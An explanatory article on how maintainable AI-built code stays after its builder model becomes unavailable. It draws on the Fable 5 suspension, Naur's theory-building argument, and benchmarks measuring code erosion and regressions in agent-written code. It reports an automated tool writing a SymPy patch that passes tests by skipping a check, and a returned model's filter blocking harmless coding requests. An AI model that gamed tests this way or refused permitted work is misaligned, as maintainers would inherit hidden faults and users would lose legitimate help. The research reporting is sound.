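# Keeping AI-built code, proofs and designs maintainable after the model that built them is gone

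## When a model becomes unavailable and its work remains

AI models now write software, prove theorems and draw up engineering designs that people keep using after the model has finished. Such a product, or artifact, is maintainable if someone can repair and extend it once the model that built it, the builder, is unavailable. The successor is the weaker model or person who looks after the artifact later, and the handover is the transfer of the work from builder to successor. Software engineering has long dealt with programmers who leave while their programs stay in use, but when a model becomes unavailable, all its users can lose the same builder at once.

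Claude Fable 5 became unavailable on Friday, June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released it as the most capable model it had offered the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time barring any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using the model. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was sending Fable a short test message about once a minute. His 37th attempt failed at 9:59 pm Eastern, less than five hours after the letter arrived, and the error message directed him to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available, Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and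 Mythos AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access began to return on July 1.

Fable left work behind after only three days of availability. On release day, it wrote almost all of a new version of LLM, a software library that Willison maintains, according to his *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* (2026). In early testing, the payments company Stripe had used the model to overhaul a codebase of 50 million lines in one day, which would have taken its engineers more than two months. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) gives that figure, which Anthropic had publicized. It also reports that when the model was cut off, developers found automated work frozen mid-task and companies rushed to substitute rival models.

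An account from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a developer named Gene, who feared that a project built entirely around Fable would be useless to Opus. He was about one day into a ten-day plan to prevent this when Fable became unavailable. Parts of his project fell back to Opus 4.8 mid-conversation. He began shutting down scheduled jobs by hand because he no longer trusted what they would do, but one still ran at three in the morning.

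### Other ways access ends

Retirement is slower and comes with warning. Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so on November 30; requests to the model now fail. On its *Model deprecations* page, the company promises at least 60 days' notice for public models. It rules out retiring Fable 5 only until June 9, 2027, a year after release, and plenty of software runs for longer than a year. Anthropic keeps the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of retired models and hopes to make old models publicly available again, but it gives no date.

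A model can also become unavailable to some users while it is still on sale. Since July 19, 2026, the cheaper Pro plan and standard team seats have not included Fable models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Those subscribers pay by usage, while subscribers on higher plans can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* says the cheaper plans effectively lost access, with a one-time $100 credit as compensation. For comparison, Willison calculated that he used $110.42 worth of Fable at list prices on his first day with it.

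In the remaining case, a laboratory withholds a model because it considers the model unsafe. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The work of a withheld model can still be released. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from an unreleased research version of Claude, so most of the mathematicians who will want to build on the proof have never had access to the model that produced it.

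Users can also lose access to a model for single requests. When Fable 5 returned in July, it had a stricter safety filter, which Anthropic says blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so a user who still has access to the model that built the work may get answers from Opus 4.8 in the middle of a repair.

All of these endings cause more disruption if only the model that built the work can maintain it. If a laboratory discovers that a widely used model behaves dangerously, it ought to be able to withdraw the model that day. But if banks and hospitals run code that no other model can safely change, withdrawal is also dangerous, and the customers have good reason to ask for a delay. Withdrawal is less disruptive when a weaker successor can take over the work. The June suspension supports only part of this argument.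 It disrupted people's work, and Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but the company complied within hours. The suspension also came after only three days of public use, when few users could have built much that depended on Fable.

### What survives the builder

Maintenance is the work that keeps an artifact useful after its first delivery. For software, this means fixing faults, updating the outside components a program relies on, and changing the program as needs change. Coding agents now do much of this work. A coding agent is a language model that receives a task, then repeatedly calls tools to read files, edit them or run commands, and observes the results until the task is done. The basic design is simple enough that in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026), an existing agent, Claude Code, built a new one from a 926-word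 description.

A test is a piece of code that runs other code and compares the result with an expected one. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's messages, commands, results and edits during a task. The difference between what ends up in the files and what stays in the trajectory matters a good deal for maintenance, and a case from Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, makes it concrete. An agent was automating the messaging service Telegram. It ran a short program that created a channel, printed the service's reply and saw where in the reply the new channel's identifier sat. Then it wrote a parser, a function that extracts the identifier from replies of that shape. The parser stays in the project. The reply that justified it appears only in the trajectory, which the next maintainer has if somebody kept it. (How much a trajectory helps a weaker model is a question with its own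 experiments.)

Files, tests and written notes remain after the model that produced them is gone. Tests have an advantage over notes because anyone can run them again, and a failure shows that something has changed. But many projects lack them. Monperrus examined 41 repositories from his own workspace whose code was written entirely by agents, and 33 had no test suite. This is more worrying because he had given his agents standing instructions to write tests. Of the other eight suites, five ran and passed, one passed with every test skipped, and two could not run in the study's closed test environment. This is one researcher's prototype code, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

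The builder's working understanding is lost. While an agent works, its context (the text it can take into account at one time) holds the files it has read, the approaches it has tried and the reasons it dropped some of them. On release day, Willison asked Fable to package the Python language to run inside a sandbox. Fable reported that it had tried the cleaner option of putting Python's standard library in a single zip file, but had used ordinary directories because Python's start-up code failed to find a component in the zip file. A maintainer who saw only the code from that stage would see the directories but not the reason for them, and might well spend an afternoon trying a zip file and running into the same problem.

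### Naur's argument, and a reply from the files

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) is the classic account of what is lost when a program's builders are gone. Naur argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, and that program text and documentation are secondary. In this sense of the word, which Naur took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, a person who has a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece corresponds to and why each piece is as it is. Most importantly, when someone asks for a change, the programmer sees how the new demand resembles what the program already does, and so where the change belongs.

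Naur's main evidence is a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on another computer. Group B was competent and motivated, and group A gave it the full annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Yet in several major cases group B proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity, although the existing structure already had the facilities it needed and the documentation discussed them at length. Group A spotted the mistakes instantly and suggested simple solutions within the structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

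Naur concluded from this that a program dies when the team that holds its theory dissolves, even if it keeps running and producing useful results. The death becomes apparent when someone asks for a change and nobody can answer intelligently. He held that rebuilding the theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible", because written rules cannot capture how to recognize the relevant similarities. He thought new programmers should usually discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh.

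His evidence is narrower than his conclusion. He relies on two cases, the other being a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines, and he knew them from his own experience or from people involved. They show that good documentation failed to convey a design to capable readers, but not that it must always fail.

Coding agents pose a different problem for Naur, since they may have no lasting theory to lose. An agent starts each session without memory of the last and rebuilds its understanding from the files. In *Knowledge as Code*, Monperrus uses this point against Naur, arguing that the theory of a program therefore has to live outside the agents, mainly in the code. On this view, Fable on Thursday was already a successor to Fable on Wednesday, and it was able to continue the work. Stripe's overhaul also fits this view, since Fable was new to that codebase.

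*A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) starts from the fact that a model does not learn during ordinary use, so on Naur's account the responsibility for carrying the theory of the program stays entirely with the human programmer. Unlike Naur, the paper holds that well-composed natural language conveys a theory very well.

If a strong model can rebuild its understanding of the work from the files each day, the files are sufficient for a strong model, but a weaker successor may rebuild less from them. In that case, losing the builder means losing the ability to reconstruct that understanding, or theory, even if the theory was never stored anywhere. Monperrus also concedes that goals, values and the reasons behind a choice cannot be executed. They can be recorded in comments beside the code, but tests won't detect whether those comments are wrong or out of date.

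Even a strong model may need something that only a person knows. Willison had asked Fable for a new feature in another of his programs, Datasette Agent, which is built on the LLM library. Fable's first solution relied on what he called "somewhat gnarly hacks". When he told the model it was also allowed to change the library, it replaced the hacks with features that the library properly supports. Willison's role resembles that of group A in Naur's compiler story, although he supplied permission rather than a deep insight into the design. Without that permission, the hacks might have stayed.

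### The upkeep that stays when the tool goes

Suppose, using invented figures, that maintaining each month's normal output takes 2% of a team's monthly capacity for as long as the code exists. After 12 months of normal work, maintenance takes 12 × 2% = 24% of the team's capacity. A second team uses a coding agent to double its output over the same 12 months, so it has 24 months' worth of code, which needs 24 × 2% = 48%. If the agent then disappears, the second team returns to its old speed with almost half of its time already committed to maintenance.

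The result depends heavily on how maintainable the agent's code is. If that code takes twice as much effort to maintain as the team's own, the debt is 96% and new work practically stops. If it takes half as much, the debt is 24%, the same as for the team that never had an agent. The calculation also holds output steady while upkeep grows. If upkeep takes time away from new code from the start, the two teams' debts are about 22% and 39%, a smaller but still large gap.

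In *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, the software consultant James Shore (2026) presents a fuller model of this kind, covering ten years. He assumes that every month spent writing code brings ten days of maintenance in the first year and five days in each later year. (Five days is about 2% of a working year, so the example above uses his long-run rate.) He counts bug fixes, cleanup and upgrades of outside components as maintenance, but not new features. In his model, an ordinary team spends more than half its time on maintenance after 31 months. The team reaches that point after 68 months if its code needs half as much maintenance, and after 10 months if it needs twice as much.

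Shore then adds an agent at month 36. If it doubles both the team's output and the maintenance work each unit of output needs, the gain is gone after about five months and the team ends up slower than if it had never used the agent. If maintenance work per unit stays normal, the gain lasts 19 months. He also removes the agent at month 60. The added speed disappears at once but the extra maintenance remains, so productivity drops sharply, then recovers a little, and at the end of the ten years is still about 5% lower than for the team without an agent. Removal leaves the team exactly where it would have been anyway in only one of his scenarios, in which the agent doubles output and halves the maintenance work per unit.

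Shore's figures are hypothetical, and the ten and five days are what a crowd of developers "might" answer in a survey he did not conduct. He thinks the exact values do not matter to his point, and says the overall shape matches what he saw at start-ups five to nine years old. He says he is not claiming that AI doubles maintenance costs; studies of how agent-written code decays have to settle that. For a handover, the useful part of his calculation is what happens when the agent is removed. Shore mentions that an agent might speed up maintenance without making the code easier to maintain. A team with such an agent would spend little time on maintenance, and would learn how hard its code is to maintain only after losing the agent.

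### How long successors stay weaker

One objection is that models improve so quickly that a stronger one will soon be available to sort out whatever the lost model left behind. The recommended replacement for a retiring model is usually a newer one, such as Sonnet 5.5 for Sonnet 4.5.

The harder case is a user who wants a model that no company or government can switch off. That user needs an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated how long such models take to match proprietary ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score on an index of many benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, level with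 Fable 5. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

These figures suggest that if Fable 5 had never come back, users would have waited at most about five months for an open-weight model of equal general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5, became downloadable on November 4, 148 days after Fable 5's release. That wait is tolerable for a company with a stable program and no urgent changes to make.

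A three-month wait is much less tolerable when someone has to close a security hole this week. The three-month figure is also less reassuring if the model that built the work was never public. Raschka counts from public release and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the builder is one of the far stronger internal models that Mills describes, the three months have not started, and they may not start for a long time if companies keep such models private. A legal limit on capability could cause the same problem, because a rule that removed one model for being too dangerous could remove every other model of that strength and keep the permitted successors weaker for as long as it lasted.

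A new model that matches the builder's benchmark score still lacks what the builder knew about a particular artifact. A stronger model can infer more from the files, but if nobody wrote down a rejected alternative, the stronger model has no record of it either. Human maintainers benefit from stronger models only if they can use and afford them. Weaker models and hurried people also keep changing an artifact in active use before a stronger model arrives, so the code that model receives will include several months of their patches.

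## How code decays when agents keep extending it

If each patch leaves the code slightly harder for the next maintainer to change, the difficulty builds up even when every patch works. Programmers knew this problem long before coding agents, but agents add code much faster than people do, and an agent starting a new session has only the files to work from.

### How one patch makes the next one harder

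*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents series of requests, each of which extends the program the agent has already written. In one series, the agent builds a command-line tool for searching source code. The first version handles only Python files and simple text patterns. Later requests add JavaScript and C++, then patterns that match the structure of code, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds Python into the logic of the first version has to rework that logic at the second request and again at the fifth. It could avoid this by starting with a general interface to which languages can be added, but it can't learn from the first request that more languages are coming.

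Orlanski and colleagues observed that agents tend to patch new logic into existing functions instead of spreading it over several focused ones. The agent starts with a request and the current files, looks for code that already does something similar, and often finds that the quickest change is to add a branch to that function. The tests pass because they check only what the program does, not how it is organized. In the next session, the agent finds a longer function with more special cases, which now looks like the natural place for such logic, so it adds another. By the fifth request, one version of the search tool had a 117-line function containing most of the program's decisions. A maintainer who wants to change one kind of search rule there has to make sure the change doesn't affect the others.

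Copying code does similar damage. On another problem, a resource manager called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard Python library to read the user's options. By the eighth request, the function had grown to 240 lines, and a hand-written loop had replaced the library call. The loop had two almost identical branches for each of seven options, one for each way of typing the option. The model never wrote a shared helper function, so a change to how the program reads options may need the same edit in as many as 14 places.

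Training may be one reason agents write bloated code. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites work showing that the reward models used in training often favor longer answers, and that one common reinforcement learning method also lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. That work did not examine code quality, so the link to bloated code is a plausible guess.

### A measure of concentrated complexity

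Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. A function that runs straight through has a complexity of 1, and each decision point, such as an "if" or a loop, adds 1. Orlanski and colleagues combine this number with the function's length to get what they call its mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

The square root keeps long but simple functions from dominating. Structural erosion is then the share of the program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

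erosion = (mass of functions with complexity above 10) ÷ (mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has three functions. The first has a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, so its mass is 12 × √100 = 120. The second has a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, so its mass is 4 × √25 = 20. The third has a complexity of 5 and 16 lines, so its mass is 5 × √16 = 20. Only the first is above the limit, so erosion is 120/160 = 0.75. Suppose an agent then adds a new feature to the first function, which grows to a complexity of 14 and 144 lines. Its mass becomes 14 × √144 = 168, and erosion rises to 168/208 = 0.81. If the agent had instead put the feature in a new function with a complexity of 3 and 36 lines, erosion would have fallen to 120/178 = 0.67.

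Erosion can fall even when the program is no easier to understand. If somebody cuts the original first function in half, giving two functions with complexities of 7 and 6, nothing in the program is above 10 and erosion drops to zero, though all 11 decisions are still there. Whether the program is easier to understand depends on whether the cut fell in a sensible place.

A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate the structure of other lines.

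### SlopCodeBench's results

The benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. Each checkpoint is one request with its own tests, and the agent never sees the tests or their results. The request describes only behavior that a user of the program could observe, so the agent chooses the internal design. The agent starts each checkpoint in a fresh environment without the earlier conversation, and only the working directory carries over.

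A program strictly solves a checkpoint if it passes all the tests, including those from every earlier checkpoint. One early mistake can therefore make the program fail every later checkpoint, so Orlanski and colleagues also report two less strict scores. The isolated score leaves out tests from earlier checkpoints. The core score counts only tests of behavior that the request explicitly states or shows.

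None of the 15 models solved any problem from start to finish. GPT 5.5 had the best strict score, at 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). Newer models have barely improved on this. In late November 2026, GPT 6 Astra led the leaderboard with 32 checkpoints, according to the *SlopCode Bench* page of Snorkel AI, a data company that helped fund the benchmark. The table compares some of the strongest runs, old and new.

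| Model and effort setting | Strict | Isolated | Core | Cost per checkpoint | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, high | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | $3.17 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | $1.51 | 0.49 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | $3.84 | 0.66 |
| Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | $7.91 | 0.47 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | $0.99 | 0.70 |
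| GPT 6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | $3.87 | 0.56 |

Core scores have risen slowly, but erosion shows no steady trend. It does seem to depend on effort. The three models listed on the leaderboard at both medium and extra high effort all produced less eroded code at the higher setting, for roughly two to four times the cost. The leaderboard also lists GPT 6 Astra at half the verbosity of GPT 5.5, but its verbosity figures are hard to trust because they are lower than those for flagged lines alone, which verbosity is supposed to include.

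Code usually got worse over the course of a problem. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs that Orlanski and colleagues examined, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 went from 3.6 to 23.7. Most of the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which increased by 96%, while the density of lines that matched the wasteful patterns hardly changed. Over the same period, the core pass rate fell from 64.6% to 35.5% and the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. The later requests may be harder, though, and the benchmark doesn't test how agents handle them when starting from a clean program.

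Code written by people is less eroded than code written by agents. Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories, taking up to 30 commits (saved changes) from the history of each. Erosion averaged 0.34 in the latest versions, against 0.68 at the agents' checkpoints, and verbosity averaged 0.19 against 0.44. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human repositories for which they had enough data, compared with 77% for the agents. Verbosity rose in 68% of human repositories, which was closer to the agents' rate.

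They also calculate that erosion grows about five times as fast in agents' code, at 0.0264 per checkpoint against 0.0053 per sampled commit. This comparison is shakier because a checkpoint adds a whole batch of features, while the gap between two sampled commits could contain a small correction or a year of work. The human repositories are also maintained projects, some of them famous, while the agents were writing new programs with no reviewer and instructions that mentioned only solving the task. A fairer test would give the same 36 problems to human programmers.

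### Asking for better code

One possible remedy is to tell the agent to write cleaner code. Orlanski and colleagues tried two such prompts on three OpenAI models. In the first, called "anti-slop", they told the agent to avoid giant functions, heavy nesting, needless checks and variables used only once. In the second, they told it to plan first, write a simple solution and then tidy it up.

Both prompts helped. With the anti-slop prompt, average erosion fell from 0.64 to 0.42 for GPT 5.3 Codex, from 0.51 to 0.28 for GPT 5.4 and from 0.49 to 0.21 for GPT 5.5. These reductions of 34% to 57% exceed the "up to a third" reported in the paper's abstract. Although the code started cleaner, it then decayed about as fast as before, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced code that improved between the first checkpoint and the last.

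The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average, and the strict score fell by an average of 2.4 points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 points with the planning prompt. GPT 5.5 lost the most, dropping from 14.8% to 9.2% and 8.2%, respectively. The better start still helps on short projects. If erosion climbs by 0.013 per checkpoint, a head start of 0.28 lasts for about 21 checkpoints. No problem in the benchmark has more than eight, but a program maintained for ten years would outlast the advantage.

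An agent can easily lose sight of a prompt given at the start of a session. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) repeated the advice after every turn in which the agent changed code. Some agents received only general advice about readable functions. Others also received a list of the functions they had just changed that had a complexity above 6, with a request to bring them under that limit. The experiment used four models, 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems and two other benchmarks.

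The general advice alone lowered final erosion on SlopCodeBench by 0.13 to 0.38, depending on the model. Adding the measurements as feedback removed nearly all the remaining erosion. Erosion fell from 0.696 to almost zero for GPT-6 Luna, and from 0.430 to almost zero for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With this feedback, it stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint, so the steady rise in the original benchmark is not inevitable.

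Much of the improvement came from cutting up functions, as in the example above. Chapados and colleagues checked for this by merging helper functions that the program called only once back into their callers, for agents with and without the measurements. For three of the four models, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion on SlopCodeBench remained. However, the cuts were often sensible. In a manual review of 20 of the largest reductions, 17 had divided the code into named concepts that a programmer could test separately. Total branching on SlopCodeBench also fell by 14% to 21% for those three models.

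Although the code was cleaner, Chapados and colleagues found no detectable effect on its correctness in hidden tests for any model. One of their analyses suggests that correctness fell slightly on SlopCodeBench when agents received reports on both complexity and test coverage. They expect the benefit to appear in larger programs that go through many more changes, which current benchmarks do not include.

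### Whether messy code hurts the next agent

In SlopCodeBench, programs with more erosion hardly failed more often at the next checkpoint, though they should if erosion makes the next change harder. The correlation between erosion and the next checkpoint's pass rate was −0.018, and the correlation with that checkpoint's cost was 0.167. Program length predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502.

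A correlation across very different programs could hide a real effect. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, controlled for this by making pairs of repositories that behave the same but differ in tidiness. For three pairs, agents degraded a clean codebase by merging helper functions into their callers, duplicating logic and adding dead code. One company repository went from 94 rule violations to 2,825. For the other three pairs, agents cleaned up a messy codebase. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on both versions of the code, 660 trials in all.

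Cleaner code did not change the agent's pass rate. In the cleaner code, the agent used 7% to 8% fewer tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and went back 34% less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt take going back as a sign that the agent was uncertain about its edit. Both work for SonarSource, which makes the analyzer that counted the violations, so their finding that messy code did not cause failures is more persuasive than the others because it goes against their employer's commercial interest. Each trial tested a single change by a capable model, and a difference too small to matter in one change might matter over hundreds.

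This evidence suggests that the mess these metrics capture makes a capable agent work somewhat harder but seldom stops it from finishing. Regressions, where a change breaks something that used to work, are a stronger sign of trouble.

### Fixes that break earlier features

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents can keep developing existing projects. Each of its 100 tasks pairs an old version of a real Python project with the tests from a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead. One agent, the architect, studies the failing tests and writes at most five requirements. A second agent, the programmer, changes the code to meet them. The benchmark then reruns the tests, and the cycle repeats for up to 20 rounds. The public release has since grown to 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

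Each round's score is the share of the gap in passing tests between the old version and the later one that the agents have closed. If the old version passes 100 tests and the later one passes 150, code that passes 130 scores 30/50 = 0.6. A loss is divided by the old version's total instead, so code that passes only 90 scores −10/100 = −0.1. The overall score can give later rounds more weight, on the assumption that maintainable code keeps improving. But a very capable model can score well with messy code, so the regression figures are more useful here.

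Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had passed before. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for only 12 of the 20 models. Chen and colleagues suspect that agents finish the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones. If so, regressions would become more common even in code that had not decayed.

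The benchmark's rules probably inflate the number of regressions, because they forbid the programmer agent from running tests. In ordinary use, a coding agent can run tests and repair what it has broken before it finishes. The programmer agent's instructions also affect the comparison with human code. On tasks they solved, all 20 models scored worse than the human developers on the Maintainability Index, a combined measure that includes cyclomatic complexity, although 15 scored better on a checker for surface style. The models also changed fewer lines than the developers did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models do the minimum and neglect the wider structure, but the prompt told the programmer agent to make only necessary changes.

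In an experiment at Anthropic, regressions occurred in a much larger program that agents had written themselves. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the researcher Nicholas Carlini (February 2026), describes how 16 copies of Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines of code, could build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

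Every session began in a fresh environment with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep extensive notes on the project's status. The agents often rewrote functions that already existed, so he assigned one to merge duplicates. He assigned another to criticize the design. Near the end, new features began to break old ones so often that he added automatic tests with stricter rules to block harmful changes. He then tried hard to remove several of the compiler's remaining limitations but did not fully succeed, reporting that "new features and bugfixes frequently broke existing functionality." He concluded that the program had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

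Carlini rated the code's quality as reasonable but far from an expert's. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler Clang, reviewed the project and compared it to "a competent textbook implementation", according to Willison in *The Claude C Compiler*. It is unclear how much of the trouble came from decay, because the remaining problems were hard ones, such as generating code small enough for an early stage of starting Linux, and several agents changing the same program at once have more chances to cause conflicts. Still, the model that built the code was available and had the notes and tests, yet it struggled to extend its own work, and a weaker successor would have had to take over at that point.

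Ordinary codebases show signs of similar habits. GitClear, which sells code analysis tools, and the toolmaker GitKraken studied 623 million code changes made between 2023 and 2026. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), duplication rose 81% from its level before AI tools, and changes to code that nobody had touched for over a year fell 74%. Code that suppresses errors without dealing with their cause became 47% more common. Such code is a particular nuisance to a successor, who has to work out which error handling is there for a reason.

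These figures are correlations, and GitClear has a commercial interest in the subject. They compare different years, and AI-assisted commits made up only about a quarter of the total, so changes in staffing, deadlines or the kinds of projects could explain part of the trend. In an earlier report on productivity, GitClear's chief executive, Harding (2026), noted that senior engineers and start-up teams tend to adopt AI first, and such differences could also affect code quality. He also told LeadDev that duplication was rising more slowly than before.

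None of this research tests what happens when a weaker model takes over a stronger model's code. In SlopCodeBench each model extends its own program, SWE-CI starts from human-written code, and Carlini's agents all ran the same model. A strong model may leave better-organized code that helps a weaker one, or it may leave tangled functions that only a strong model can follow. One direct test would be to stop a strong model halfway through each SlopCodeBench problem, have a weaker model continue from its files, and compare the results with those of the weaker model continuing its own first half. Trivedi and Schmitt ran a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on their clean and messy repositories, but it passed too few of the tasks for them to measure how much the mess had hindered it.

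## How code that passes its tests can mislead the next maintainer

A test checks what a program does on the inputs the test writer chose. Two versions of a function can pass every test and still behave differently on other inputs. Messy code is a separate problem, since both versions can be short and tidy.

Take a function that looks up the network port of a service in a table of settings. Both versions here are invented:

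```python
# Version A
def port_for(service, settings):
    return settings[service]

# Version B
def port_for(service, settings):
    return settings.get(service, 8080)
```

The project's only test asks for the mail port from a table that lists mail under port 25, and both versions return 25. If the table doesn't contain the service, version A raises an error called KeyError and version B returns 8080. Some months later, users want the program to try a second, system-wide table when their own lacks an entry. The next maintainer adds this:

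```python
def find_port(service, user_settings, system_settings):
    try:
        return port_for(service, user_settings)
    except KeyError:
        return port_for(service, system_settings)
```

The new function works with version A, but with version B the program never raises the KeyError, so it returns 8080 without checking the second table. The maintainer will probably look for the mistake in the new function, which is correct. Replacing version B with version A is also risky, because other code may now depend on getting 8080.

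When two versions of a function have the same signature (the function's name and inputs), only someone who reads the body will notice the difference. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents made unintended changes to function bodies in up to 59% of cases, but the rate for signatures was almost always below 5%. A formal contract that states which inputs a function accepts and which errors it raises could catch some of these changes, but few projects have one.

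*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy rejected ordinary points because it wrongly treated their coordinates as imaginary. The developers fixed the faulty check. An automated tool instead wrote a patch that skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy would also accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary. That patch passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bug reports and requests in open-source projects.

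Wang and colleagues compared test-passing patches from three AI coding tools with the developers' own fixes and found that 29.6% of the patches behaved differently on some input. Many of these differences may be harmless. They examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and found that 28.6% were certainly wrong.

### Replacing human functions with an agent's

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether code written by an agent makes the next task harder. Their method, CodeThread, starts from a benchmark task that asks for a change to a real project. They remove the bodies of certain functions, keeping the signatures, and a language model describes what the missing code should do. A coding agent then rewrites the functions from that description. This gives two copies of the project, one with the human functions and one with the agent's.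 The same model then attempts the benchmark task on each copy.

The agent's functions had to pass all the tests of the project's existing behavior, so any difference between the copies was one those tests had missed. The functions also had to fail the tests for the follow-on issue, because otherwise the agent would already have solved it.

Patel and colleagues drew 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, covering 78 projects and ten programming languages. Four models each attempted every follow-on issue once on each copy of the code. The table shows the percentage solved on human code and then on agent code, for the tasks on which all four models had produced valid replacement functions. The count of 16 for FeatBench comes from the paper, and the other counts were calculated from its percentages.

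| Benchmark | Shared tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 99 | 71.7 → 66.7 | 62.6 → 61.6 | 65.7 → 62.6 | 74.7 → 68.7 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 32 | 53.1 → 50.0 | 46.9 → 50.0 | 62.5 → 59.4 | 65.6 → 62.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | 46.3 → 38.6 | 39.0 → 39.8 | 45.2 → 32.0 | 43.6 → 36.7 |
| FeatBench | 16 | 50.0 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 43.8 | 62.5 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 56.2 |

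The resolve rate was lower on agent code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM on SWE-Bench Pro, which has long changes across several files. In the other four comparisons, the rate on agent code was the same or higher, but mostly by tiny margins. Claude's 6.2-point gain on FeatBench and GPT-5's 3.1-point gain on SWE-Bench Multilingual each come from a single task. GPT-5's 12.5-point loss on FeatBench comes from only two.

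The results are steadier when the benchmarks are combined, with three of the four models solving fewer of the 406 shared tasks on agent code than on human code. Claude solved 216 on human code and 191 on its own, MiniMax dropped from 217 to 192, and GLM dropped from 212 to 173. GPT-5 solved 187 on both.

The drop in resolve rate also varied by type of task. Averaged over the models, it was 8.2 points for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does), 6.3 for new features and 4.1 for bug fixes. The refactoring figure is based on 70 tasks, and results varied widely between models, from a 15.7-point loss for GLM to a 2.9-point gain for GPT-5.

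### What predicted the failures

To find out why agent code did worse, Patel and colleagues looked at the 454 cases in which a model solved the issue on one copy but not the other. In 64.3% of them, the model succeeded only on the human code. They ran a logistic regression on the 405 cases with complete data to estimate how each feature of the code changed the odds that the model succeeded on the human copy rather than the agent copy.

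The features included four static metrics, two of complexity and two of length, which are computed without running the code. None of the four, measured on the inherited functions, predicted which copy would work. A change in how the agent's functions checked their inputs or handled errors did predict it. Such changes include added or missing checks, silent defaults like the one in version B, and different treatment of exceptions. When there was such a change, the odds that only the human copy worked were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92).

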